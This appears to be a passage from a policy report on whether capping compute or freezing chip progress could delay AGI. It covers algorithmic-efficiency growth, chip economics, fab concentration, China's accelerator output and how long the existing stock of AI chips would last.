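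Yudkowsky thinks AGI could need less computation than the brain usefully performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain must spread its work across billions of them. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse is not always possible, because some calculations need each step's result before the next can start. Neurons are also noisy, and Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy physically required for its calculations. He thinks it very unlikely that evolution found the most efficient design.

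He also rejects using the brain to predict when AGI will arrive. The brain runs on 20 watts, but no one would have forecast AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. He thinks AGI will require less compute as its builders come to understand intelligence better, so he wants any cap to come down over time.

Yudkowsky's critics point to the history of AI. Compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers has, and many successful methods became useful only once there was hardware to run them. Some critics also dispute the physics and think the brain is already close to the limit for a practical computer. The historical argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's, since people could need large computers to discover an AGI design that needs very little compute to run. In that case, a hardware limit would delay AGI for as long as it kept people from discovering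 the design.

### How long a gap would last

Suppose AGI, built with today's methods, needs 10,000 times more training compute than the cap allows. This number is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real gap. If efficiency keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, which is the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, it closes the gap in

ln(10,000) / ln(3.5) ≈ 7.4 years

A 10,000-fold gain in software efficiency would take four years at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, or about 20 years at the 1.6-fold annual rate from the small-model contest.

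This assumes that methods keep improving at a steady rate under the cap. If the cap also freezes the compute available for experiments, the growth law for frozen hardware applies instead. Setting it equal to a 10,000-fold gain and solving for time gives

t = (10,000^β − 1) / (βg)

where g is again about 1.25 and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The table does the same for smaller gaps. All its inputs are illustrative.

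| Compute AGI needs, relative to the cap | Efficiency keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | Experiments frozen, β = 0.2 | Experiments frozen, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 100 times | 3.7 years | 6 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 times | 7.4 years | 21 years | 158 years |

A cap delays AGI far longer if governments impose it while AI is still a long way from AGI. The freeze on experiments could then last for generations. If AI is already close to AGI, freezing experiments hardly helps, because methods are still improving almost as fast as before.

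Closing the 10,000-fold gap could take 21 years or 158, depending on β, which is hard to estimate from past data. When compute and efficiency both grow steadily, their growth rates give only the ratio λ/β, where λ sets how much extra experiments speed up progress. If that ratio is about 0.95, the figure that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, doubling the compute for experiments would speed up progress by 14% with β = 0.2 and by 39% with β = 0.5. So anyone who thinks extra experiments speed up progress a great deal should also expect a freeze on experiment compute to cause a longer delay.

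### Can more research labour replace experiments?

The long waits in the table depend on the assumption that researchers cannot make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. They might design each experiment more carefully, or learn from small runs what they would otherwise test in large ones. But they eventually have to try their ideas out. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that the most valuable methods may look unimpressive in small tests, so a limit on compute could prevent researchers from finding them.

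Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the two inputs replace each other easily. When it is below 1, each is of limited use without more of the other, and at zero they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

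For example, suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. With σ = 0.5, its research effort almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never take it past double. With σ = 2.58, its research effort rises about 35-fold. Under a hardware cap, AI systems that can do research would therefore make little difference in the first case and a very large difference in the second.

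Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the prices of compute and staff. Their basic model gave σ = 2.58. A second model, which counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

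The two results conflict because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment near full size. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that they seemed to be replacing people with chips. But their largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near full size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The question is therefore whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

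The data cannot settle this. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The researchers also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second model's equation, which makes part of the close fit automatic. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

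Both also worked on the September 2026 survey by Cunningham and colleagues, which still cites their attempt to measure σ as the only one and calls its findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model that leaves out compute for experiments, but acknowledges that a shortage of it could hold back progress.

Cunningham and colleagues use a method that doesn't require σ. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if compute and human labour stopped growing, which is close to what would happen under a strict cap. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI must raise research productivity enough that the next one comes faster. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by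 at least 15%.

So far, better AI seems to have raised productivity by less than that. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is too high. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, so the estimate works out to a gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, progress on fixed hardware would gradually slow down, although the gain per point appears to be rising.

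The 15% threshold depends on how fast methods have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year. Using Epoch AI's tenfold figure and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7%, which Anthropic would already have passed. But if much of the measured improvement came from larger training runs, which is disputed, researchers deserve less credit for it and the threshold would be higher.

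Companies are betting that AI labour is worth some of their compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. But there are signs of diminishing returns. When METR had AI agents work on the small-model training contest, they quickly found cheap improvements, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly.

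### AI that needs fewer experiments

AI systems could also compensate for a shortage of compute by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI always wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

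Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the growth law, choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as doubling the compute for them, so effective compute for experiments could keep growing even if chips were frozen. If AI's efficiency with experiments kept doubling every 14 months, the old pace, and λ/β is 0.95, growth in algorithmic efficiency would settle at about 1.75-fold a year instead of slowing forever. A 10,000-fold gap would then close in about 16 years at most, and much sooner at the recent pace. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would set off runaway progress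 rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the recent trend covers less than a year.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. If we ignore how much compute each system used, scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The AI systems have mainly become quicker at reaching good answers. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

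Each task also gave the systems a fast, reliable measure of whether an idea had worked, which real research rarely provides. When the researchers withheld this score on four of the tasks, efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The AI systems were also worse than the experts at distinguishing real improvements from luck. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

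The biggest doubt is whether small experiments can identify the most important methods. Forty hours on one H100 is at most about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and a training run on ten thousand H100s for 90 days is about 200,000 times larger. If the most important methods show their value only in large runs, being good at choosing small experiments will not be enough to find them. If small experiments are enough, a cap would leave AI researchers with most of what they need. A cap also would not remove the systems that companies have already trained, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the computing, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

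## Can progress in chips be held back, and at what cost?

Better methods would offset part of any hardware limit, and better chips would offset more if companies could keep improving them. Companies keep improving chips because each generation has so far earned enough to pay for the next. A government that wanted to slow this progress would have to break that cycle.

### How one generation pays for the next

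A fab production unit for 2-nanometre chips, which are among the most advanced on sale, costs roughly $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (July 2026). It can start processing about 20,000 wafers a month, each a silicon disc that holds dozens of large AI chips or several hundred phone chips.

Suppose a new fab costs $30 billion and can process 2.4 million wafers over ten years. The building and machines add $12,500 to the cost of each wafer if the fab runs at full capacity for that time, and $25,000 if it runs at half capacity. Chipmakers therefore need huge sales to make a new fab worthwhile.

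Volume also lowers costs because engineers learn from what they make. They discover which steps ruin chips and fix them. Economists describe the result with the experience curve:

C(n) = C₁ × n^(−b)

C(n) is the cost of one more unit after a company has made n units, C₁ is the cost at the start, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. With b = 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If n is counted in millions and C₁ is $100, a chip costs $100 after the first million, $80 after two million, and about $51 after eight million.

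If total production has been doubling every year, three more years of doubling would bring it to 64 million and lower the cost to $26. If a government instead held output at 4 million a year, the amount made in the last year before the cap, the cost after three years would be $38, and reaching $26 would take 14 years. A production cap would therefore slow the fall in costs but not end it.

*Slowing Moore's Law* (Gwern Branwen, 2012, since updated) reports that researchers have found such curves in about sixty products and technologies. The curves don't prove that higher output lowers costs, because output usually grows steadily over the same years in which laboratories make cost-cutting discoveries. Some of those discoveries would have been made even if output hadn't grown, and to that extent a cap on output would slow the fall in costs by less than the formula suggests.

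Sales also pay for the next process node. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had about $40 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit. A year of profit at that rate would more than cover the $60 billion to $64 billion it plans to spend on fabs and equipment in 2026. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue.

TSMC adjusts how much it builds to demand. In July it raised its forecast of sales growth for the year from about 30% to just over 40%, and its investment budget by $8 billion. It now builds or converts nine fab sections a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. The link is looser over a few months. In October TSMC raised the growth forecast again, to 44%, but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%,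 leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

### Every doubling takes more researchers

Progress in chips also depends on finding ways to make transistors smaller, which has become much harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the calculation. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors where they could. They divided the total by the earnings of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Progress per researcher therefore fell by a factor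 of 18, or 6.8% a year.

The estimated decline in research productivity ranges from a factor of 8, on the most conservative measure of research, to 26, on the broadest measure of the whole industry. If the records miss research from the early years, the true decline is smaller. To limit that error, the data include companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Even a factor of 8 suggests that the industry sustained Moore's law by spending more and more on research.

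These figures allow a rough estimate of how a cut in research would affect progress in chips. The growth law for AI methods under frozen compute comes from the same branch of economics, and it also applies to chips if the number of transistors replaces algorithmic efficiency and researchers replace experiments. If twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, the averages found by Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 0.2. The table applies the growth law with that value.

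| Chip research | Gain in transistors per chip over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 6.8% a year | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Held at its present level | 14 times | 80 times |
| Cut in half, then held there | 4 times | 14 times |

If research effort is held level, chips improve as much in ten years as they would in a little under eight years on the old trend. If it is halved, they make about four years' worth of progress. The cuts slow progress somewhat less if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Physical limits could also slow chips more than any of these rows show, and some engineers think they already have.

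A cut in research would take years to affect the chips on sale, because companies have already done much of the research for the next nodes. TSMC expects volume production of its A14 node to begin in 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October 2026 earnings call.

A fall in demand would slow chip progress more than a cut in research alone. It would leave fabs partly idle, slow the learning that comes from making chips in volume, and leave companies with less money for research. Ending subsidies would probably slow progress least. Subsidies once covered a large share of the cost of some fabs, and New York State reportedly paid $1 billion towards one that cost $4.6 billion. TSMC can now pay for new fabs out of profit, so its subsidies mostly influence where it builds, though weaker companies might still give up without subsidies.

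Governments are currently trying to expand chipmaking rather than hold it back. In 2026 the United States cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods in exchange for a promise of $250 billion in investment, much of it in chipmaking.

### The case for regulating fabs

Gwern used these economics to argue for regulation, but his concern was brain emulation, not delaying AGI. Brain emulation is scanning a human brain in detail and running it as a program, and some people consider emulations untrustworthy and dangerous. He cites estimates that running one would take between 10^18 and 10^43 FLOP per second, depending on how much detail the program has to copy. AGI designed from scratch might need far less, given good algorithms. He therefore expected slower chips to raise the chance that AGI would arrive before emulation, which is nearly the opposite of what a hardware limit on AGI is meant to do.

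His reasoning about fabs doesn't depend on that aim. Building a fab had become so expensive that only five companies could make chips at the 20-to-22-nanometre nodes, compared with 20 at the older 130-nanometre node. Designers all over the world rely on these few companies to make the chips for almost every kind of product, so a regulator who controlled the fabs would control everything that depends on them.

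Gwern argued that strict rules would still slow progress if, as one objection holds, they drove chipmaking into many small fabs that nobody can watch. Fabs are large because large ones make each chip much more cheaply, so small fabs would make expensive chips. He also doubted that anyone could hide a modern fab, which needs tens of megawatts of power and a lot of purified water. Illegal drug laboratories stay hidden because they are small and use simple methods, many of them a century old.

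He compared the task with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s many people expected most industrial countries to build them. By his count only eight countries had them in 2012, and the newer nuclear powers had fairly crude designs. He concluded that the most advanced form of a technology is much easier to control than its older forms.

That is encouraging for a freeze on chip progress, which only has to stop the next node. It is less encouraging for delaying AGI, because a company can get more computing power by connecting more older chips, whereas building many crude bombs does not give a country an advanced one.

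Gwern saw the politics as the weak point. He thought China was very unlikely to join an effort to slow chips, since its government depends on economic growth and tends to see international agreements as tools of its rivals. He asked only whether slowing chips could work, and did not argue that it would be worth the cost.

The concentration Gwern described still exists, but the finances have changed. TSMC's revenue in 2010 was $14 billion, and a fab it was building two years later cost more than $9 billion, or about eight months of that revenue. A 2-nanometre unit now costs two to three months of revenue, though the comparison is rough because the two plants differ in size. Gwern took seriously several forecasts that rising costs would slow or stop Moore's law without any intervention, some as early as 2014. Chipmakers have since gone through several more nodes. A regulator today could not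 count on rising costs to help slow progress, and would face companies with far more to lose.

Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, proposed a similar policy before Gwern did. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), he argued that laws cannot stop people from writing intelligent programs, because a small team anywhere might take the last step. He called for a ban on making faster chips, because powerful chips need large investments and complicated machinery. He modeled the ban on controls over nuclear fuel, writing that governments control the fuel because it is very hard to make, while a bomb is fairly easy to build for anyone who has it.

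Berglas saw a serious problem with his own plan, which was that existing computers might already be powerful enough for AGI, especially if someone linked many together. Ideally, he therefore wanted governments to make new processors weaker than existing ones and destroy the existing ones. According to a note in *Slowing Moore's Law*, he no longer believes that anyone can effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

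### What happened to hard drives after the floods

No government has seriously tried to slow Moore's law, so nobody knows how chipmakers would recover from an interruption. Gwern looked for evidence in a related industry, hard drives. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck a region with about a quarter of the world's manufacturing capacity for them. Western Digital, one of the largest makers, reopened one plant in December, but others stayed shut until March 2012. Shipments took until September 2012 to recover.

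Gwern assumed that the price of a given amount of storage had been halving every year. He had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for about $50 in March 2011, so a similar one should have cost $25 a year later. It cost about $100. That is four times the expected price, or two missed halvings, so he estimated that the floods had set prices back by two years.

Drive prices did not fall fast enough after the flooding to return to their old trend, even though engineers could go on designing better drives while the plants were under water. Gwern predicted only that prices would resume falling at the old pace, but they fell more slowly than that. He expected a dollar to buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, and it bought 33.

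Gwern's assumed trend was probably too steep. Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, saw its cost per gigabyte fall by 45% in the two years to January 2011, which is a halving about every 2.3 years. But its records support the two-year setback, whatever the earlier trend was. Backblaze paid 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and as much as 6 cents afterwards, and it did not get back to 4 cents until September 2013, two years later. Gwern's own prices then fell by about 39% between August 2012 and August 2014, which is close to Backblaze's pace before the floods. This suggests that the old trend roughly resumed after a delay of about two years.

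Mergers are a rival explanation, because the industry had shrunk from scores of companies to three, and companies with few competitors have less reason to cut prices. Western Digital and Seagate had each agreed to buy a competitor in 2011, before the floods. Customers were also moving from desktop computers to tablets, which do not use hard drives, so there was less money to develop better drives.

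The floods probably caused the jump in prices, since mergers cannot explain why it came in the month the water arrived. But mergers are a good explanation for why prices stayed high and why progress later slowed further. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, long after the plants had reopened. If mergers did help to keep prices high, two years overstates the effect of lost production alone. The episode is also a single case from a mature industry, and chipmakers with booming sales might recover faster.

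### What ordinary buyers would pay

People who bought hard drives in 2012 paid more because of a problem they didn't cause. A limit on general-purpose hardware would affect far more people, and shortages of memory chips give some idea of how.

AI accelerators need a lot of fast memory, and the companies that make it also make the memory in phones and laptops. When AI companies buy more, less capacity is left for everyone else. In 2026 their demand made memory scarce and raised the prices of phones and computers.

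An earlier shortage was hardest on buyers with the least bargaining power. In 1993 an explosion at a Japanese chemical plant destroyed the main source of a resin used in packaging memory chips. The price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks. According to press reports that Gwern collected, large computer makers with long-term contracts paid about $30 more per machine, while small ones paid $100 to $150 more.

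A production cap on ordinary chips would probably have similar effects for as long as it lasted. A chip-progress freeze would be milder, because companies could still make as many of today's chips as people wanted. The main loss would be future improvements. Without a freeze, if transistor counts kept doubling every two years at the same price, a dollar would buy 32 times as many transistors after a decade. Phones would improve by less than that, since screens and batteries improve more slowly, but under a freeze cheap phones would stop gaining the abilities of expensive ones.

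People would lose much more than Berglas thought if computers were limited to the power of a 1990 desktop. He suggested that such a machine, running at 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory, could handle almost every useful application except games with elaborate graphics. That was doubtful when he wrote it and is wrong now. One uncompressed photo from a 12-megapixel phone camera takes up 36 megabytes. Hospitals could not process modern scans on such machines, and weather services could not run their forecasts.

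Gwern took the costs more seriously. He expected a limit to act like a minimum price for computing, which would hurt poor countries and slow economic growth, and he wrote that poverty and any delay in growth both kill people.

### A general freeze or a limit on accelerators

A limit on AI accelerators alone would spare most of these buyers. It might even help them at first, because AI companies would need less memory, leaving more for phones. The later effects are less certain. AI chips now bring in much of the money that pays for new nodes. If a production cap took that money away, phone makers would have to pay for more of each node themselves or wait longer for it. An accelerator cap could therefore slow progress in ordinary chips too, though less than a general freeze would.

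A limit on AI accelerators alone would be harder to define than a general freeze, because the same node can make both phone processors and accelerators. A general freeze could forbid new nodes, but an accelerator limit would have to cap each chip's speed, memory or connections to other chips, and companies would have reason to design products just outside the definition. Packaging would be more practical to control. Accelerators need an advanced kind that joins the processor closely to stacks of memory, while phone chips mostly use simpler kinds. Tom's Hardware reports that capacity for this advanced packaging, not for making wafers, currently limits accelerator production.

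A limit on accelerators stops being effective once ordinary computers can do the same work. A good laptop can do perhaps 10^13 FLOP per second on neural network calculations, a hundredth of an H100's speed. A training run that uses ten thousand H100s would take about a million such laptops, and they couldn't exchange data fast enough. But if better methods cut the compute needed for that run 10,000-fold, a hundred laptops would be enough.

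By then a general freeze would also be useless, because people would already own the laptops. A freeze helps only if ordinary computers are too weak for AGI today but would become powerful enough in the next decade or two. How much it helps depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose a group with ordinary computers has 10,000 times too little compute. If methods become 3.5 times as efficient each year and chips double in computing power every two years, the group closes the gap in 5.8 years. With chips frozen, it takes 7.4 years, so the freeze delays the group by about a year and a half. If methods become only 1.6 times as efficient each year, the delay is about eight years.

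Even those gains depend on a working limit on accelerators, because without one, a well-funded company would reach AGI on accelerators first. A general freeze makes sense mainly as a second barrier, when accelerators are already controlled and methods are improving slowly. It would have made more sense decades ago, when ordinary computers were far weaker.

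## Who can make advanced chips, and how many already exist?

A production cap on AI accelerators works only if it covers everyone who could make up the shortfall. Few could in late 2026, because outside China only one to three companies can carry out each of the hardest steps in making an accelerator. A cap would not restrict the tens of millions of accelerators that companies have already bought.

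### From a design to a finished accelerator

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's accelerators. Designing a leading one takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Engineers cannot place billions of transistors by hand, so they use electronic design automation, software that lays out a chip and checks that it will work. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German company Siemens sell most of this software. Google and Amazon were not chip companies, but both have started designing their own accelerators since 2015. Chip designers still need a fab to agree to manufacture their chips.

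The fab prints the design onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, which weigh about 165 tons each. ASML delivered its first experimental machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in volume production until 2019. China is trying to build its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI thinks it probably won't succeed until after 2030. A fab without EUV can print each fine layer in several passes with older machines, but this is slower, costs more and makes errors more likely.

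Foundries make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC's share of foundry revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all chips, including simple ones for cars and appliances. TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines and could make some of these chips.

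Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of stacked chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it, and Nvidia takes about half of the world's output. HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, although Tom's Hardware now says the tightest limit is packaging.

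Packaging joins separate dies (single pieces of silicon) into one working unit. A fab cannot print a die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM on a base layer with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this packaging too. Chinese firms would have less trouble with packaging than with EUV or HBM, because companies such as JCET have packaged simpler chips for decades and can still buy many of the tools.

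| Step | Who can do it at the leading edge | Home governments |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Making the processor | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | mainly TSMC | Taiwan |

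### Whose consent a cap would need

A production cap needs the consent of every government whose companies could expand when the others stop. Outside China, those are Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If only Taiwan agreed, Nvidia would take its designs to Samsung and Intel, which would need years to replace TSMC's output but would have a strong incentive to try. South Korea and the United States could also enforce a cap by restricting memory chips alone, as long as China's memory makers stay far behind. The Netherlands could stop anyone from adding EUV machines, but this would have less effect at first because the machines ASML has already sold would keep working.

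New fabs are spreading chip production to more countries, but not to many more companies. TSMC is building several fabs in Arizona and others in Japan and Germany. The first Arizona fab already makes 4-nanometre chips for Nvidia, while TSMC planned the German fab for much older nodes. The Arizona fabs give the US government direct power over part of TSMC's output, but a regulator would still be dealing with the same company.

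The only real newcomer is Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, which planned to make 2-nanometre chips in volume by 2027 using technology from IBM. Its plan allowed five years, even with money from a rich government, a technology licence and permission to buy from ASML. A newcomer without those advantages is unlikely to be quicker.

China belongs on the list already, because it has companies for every step except EUV.

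### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an Nvidia H100. Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is Huawei's main constraint. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei mostly stockpiled before export rules took effect, and 80,000 will use HBM smuggled in during 2026. The remaining 750,000 will use slower memory. The stockpile should run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is two generations behind in HBM but is expanding production. It was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts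 expect 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

SMIC makes a growing share of the processors, and it works without EUV lithography. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

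SMIC also has to discard many dies. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Large dies therefore fail far more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's phone processors, at 137 square millimetres each, come out working. With the same density of defects, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 accelerator and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950. The 70% is an assumption, but it shows why Huawei probably accepted smaller dies.

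### Is China catching up?

People who think the gap is closing point to the speed of Chinese companies' progress. Huawei brought the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and plans a new generation every year through 2029. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents this as part of an industry-wide advance. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in a single quarter. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that SMIC's monthly capacity was equivalent to 1.12 million eight-inch wafers by the end of September, up from 1.02 million a year earlier.

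Much of this evidence concerns other kinds of chip. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) attributes SMIC's growth to early orders for PC and laptop parts, flash memory and the supporting chips in AI servers. The new CXMT memory that Ma describes is for phones and laptops, not HBM. When Huawei announced the faster schedule, it admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

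A better argument that the gap is closing is that Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. It plans to ship systems this year that link up to 8,192 accelerators, while Nvidia's fastest connections join 72. Chips at opposite ends of such a system exchange data much more slowly than neighbouring chips do, so the benefit depends on software that keeps most data moving between nearby chips. Huawei's software is still weak. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

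In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, which would fit in more transistors without EUV. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not plan to use it in accelerators until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made on a much denser process.

The argument that Nvidia's lead over Huawei is widening rests on Nvidia's progress. Its best chip is now about 7 times as fast as Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, in which Nvidia's 2026 output is only about 25 times Huawei's.

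Epoch AI's model explains how both sides can find support. It compares Nvidia with what Huawei could make using Chinese HBM alone:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap is closing quickly while the chip design gap widens, and the combined ratio halves. But Nvidia's output would rise to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year and Huawei's to about 1 million, so the absolute gap would grow enormously. A race between the two countries looks lopsided until at least 2030, after which the forecasts diverge. One commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum thread about Huawei's systems, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States, since by then it may have EUV lithography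 and American companies may be short of electricity.

For a production cap, China's absolute output matters more than its share of world output. If every other country stopped making accelerators, Huawei would still make about half as much compute in 2026 as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about as much as the whole world added in 2025. A cap without China might therefore limit the supply of compute for a few years, but Chinese production would badly undermine it by the end of the decade.

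### The chips that already exist

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then, according to Epoch AI, if chips take three months to install. This measure compares chips by theoretical peak speed and ignores differences in memory, networking and software, so it overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

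Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Buyers bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at that pace they would buy about 33 million in 2026. That would bring total sales to a little over 50 million by the end of 2026, with perhaps 40 million installed. Other figures are consistent with this rough total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for 23 million of the 2026 sales, and shipments of Google's own accelerators reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

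Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggled chips could raise China's share noticeably.

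The chips are also concentrated in few places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of all AI compute. A government could limit the use of much of the existing stock by dealing with a handful of American companies.

### How long the stock would last

AI chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. If production stopped now, the last of them would fail around the end of 2029 if they last three years, or around the end of 2032 if they last six. About 60% of the stock is less than a year old, so most of it would keep working until close to those dates.

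After a halt, chips would probably last closer to the long estimate, or beyond it. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more calculation for the same electricity. Epoch AI found that, from Nvidia's V100 of 2017 onwards, the median time between a chip's release and the last leading AI model trained on it was 3.9 years. That figure measures how soon better chips arrived. Without better chips to buy, owners would keep old ones running, repair them and strip broken servers for parts.

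A halt would therefore take years to reduce the world's compute. The total in use would rise in the first months as companies installed chips they had already received.

### How many training runs the stock could support

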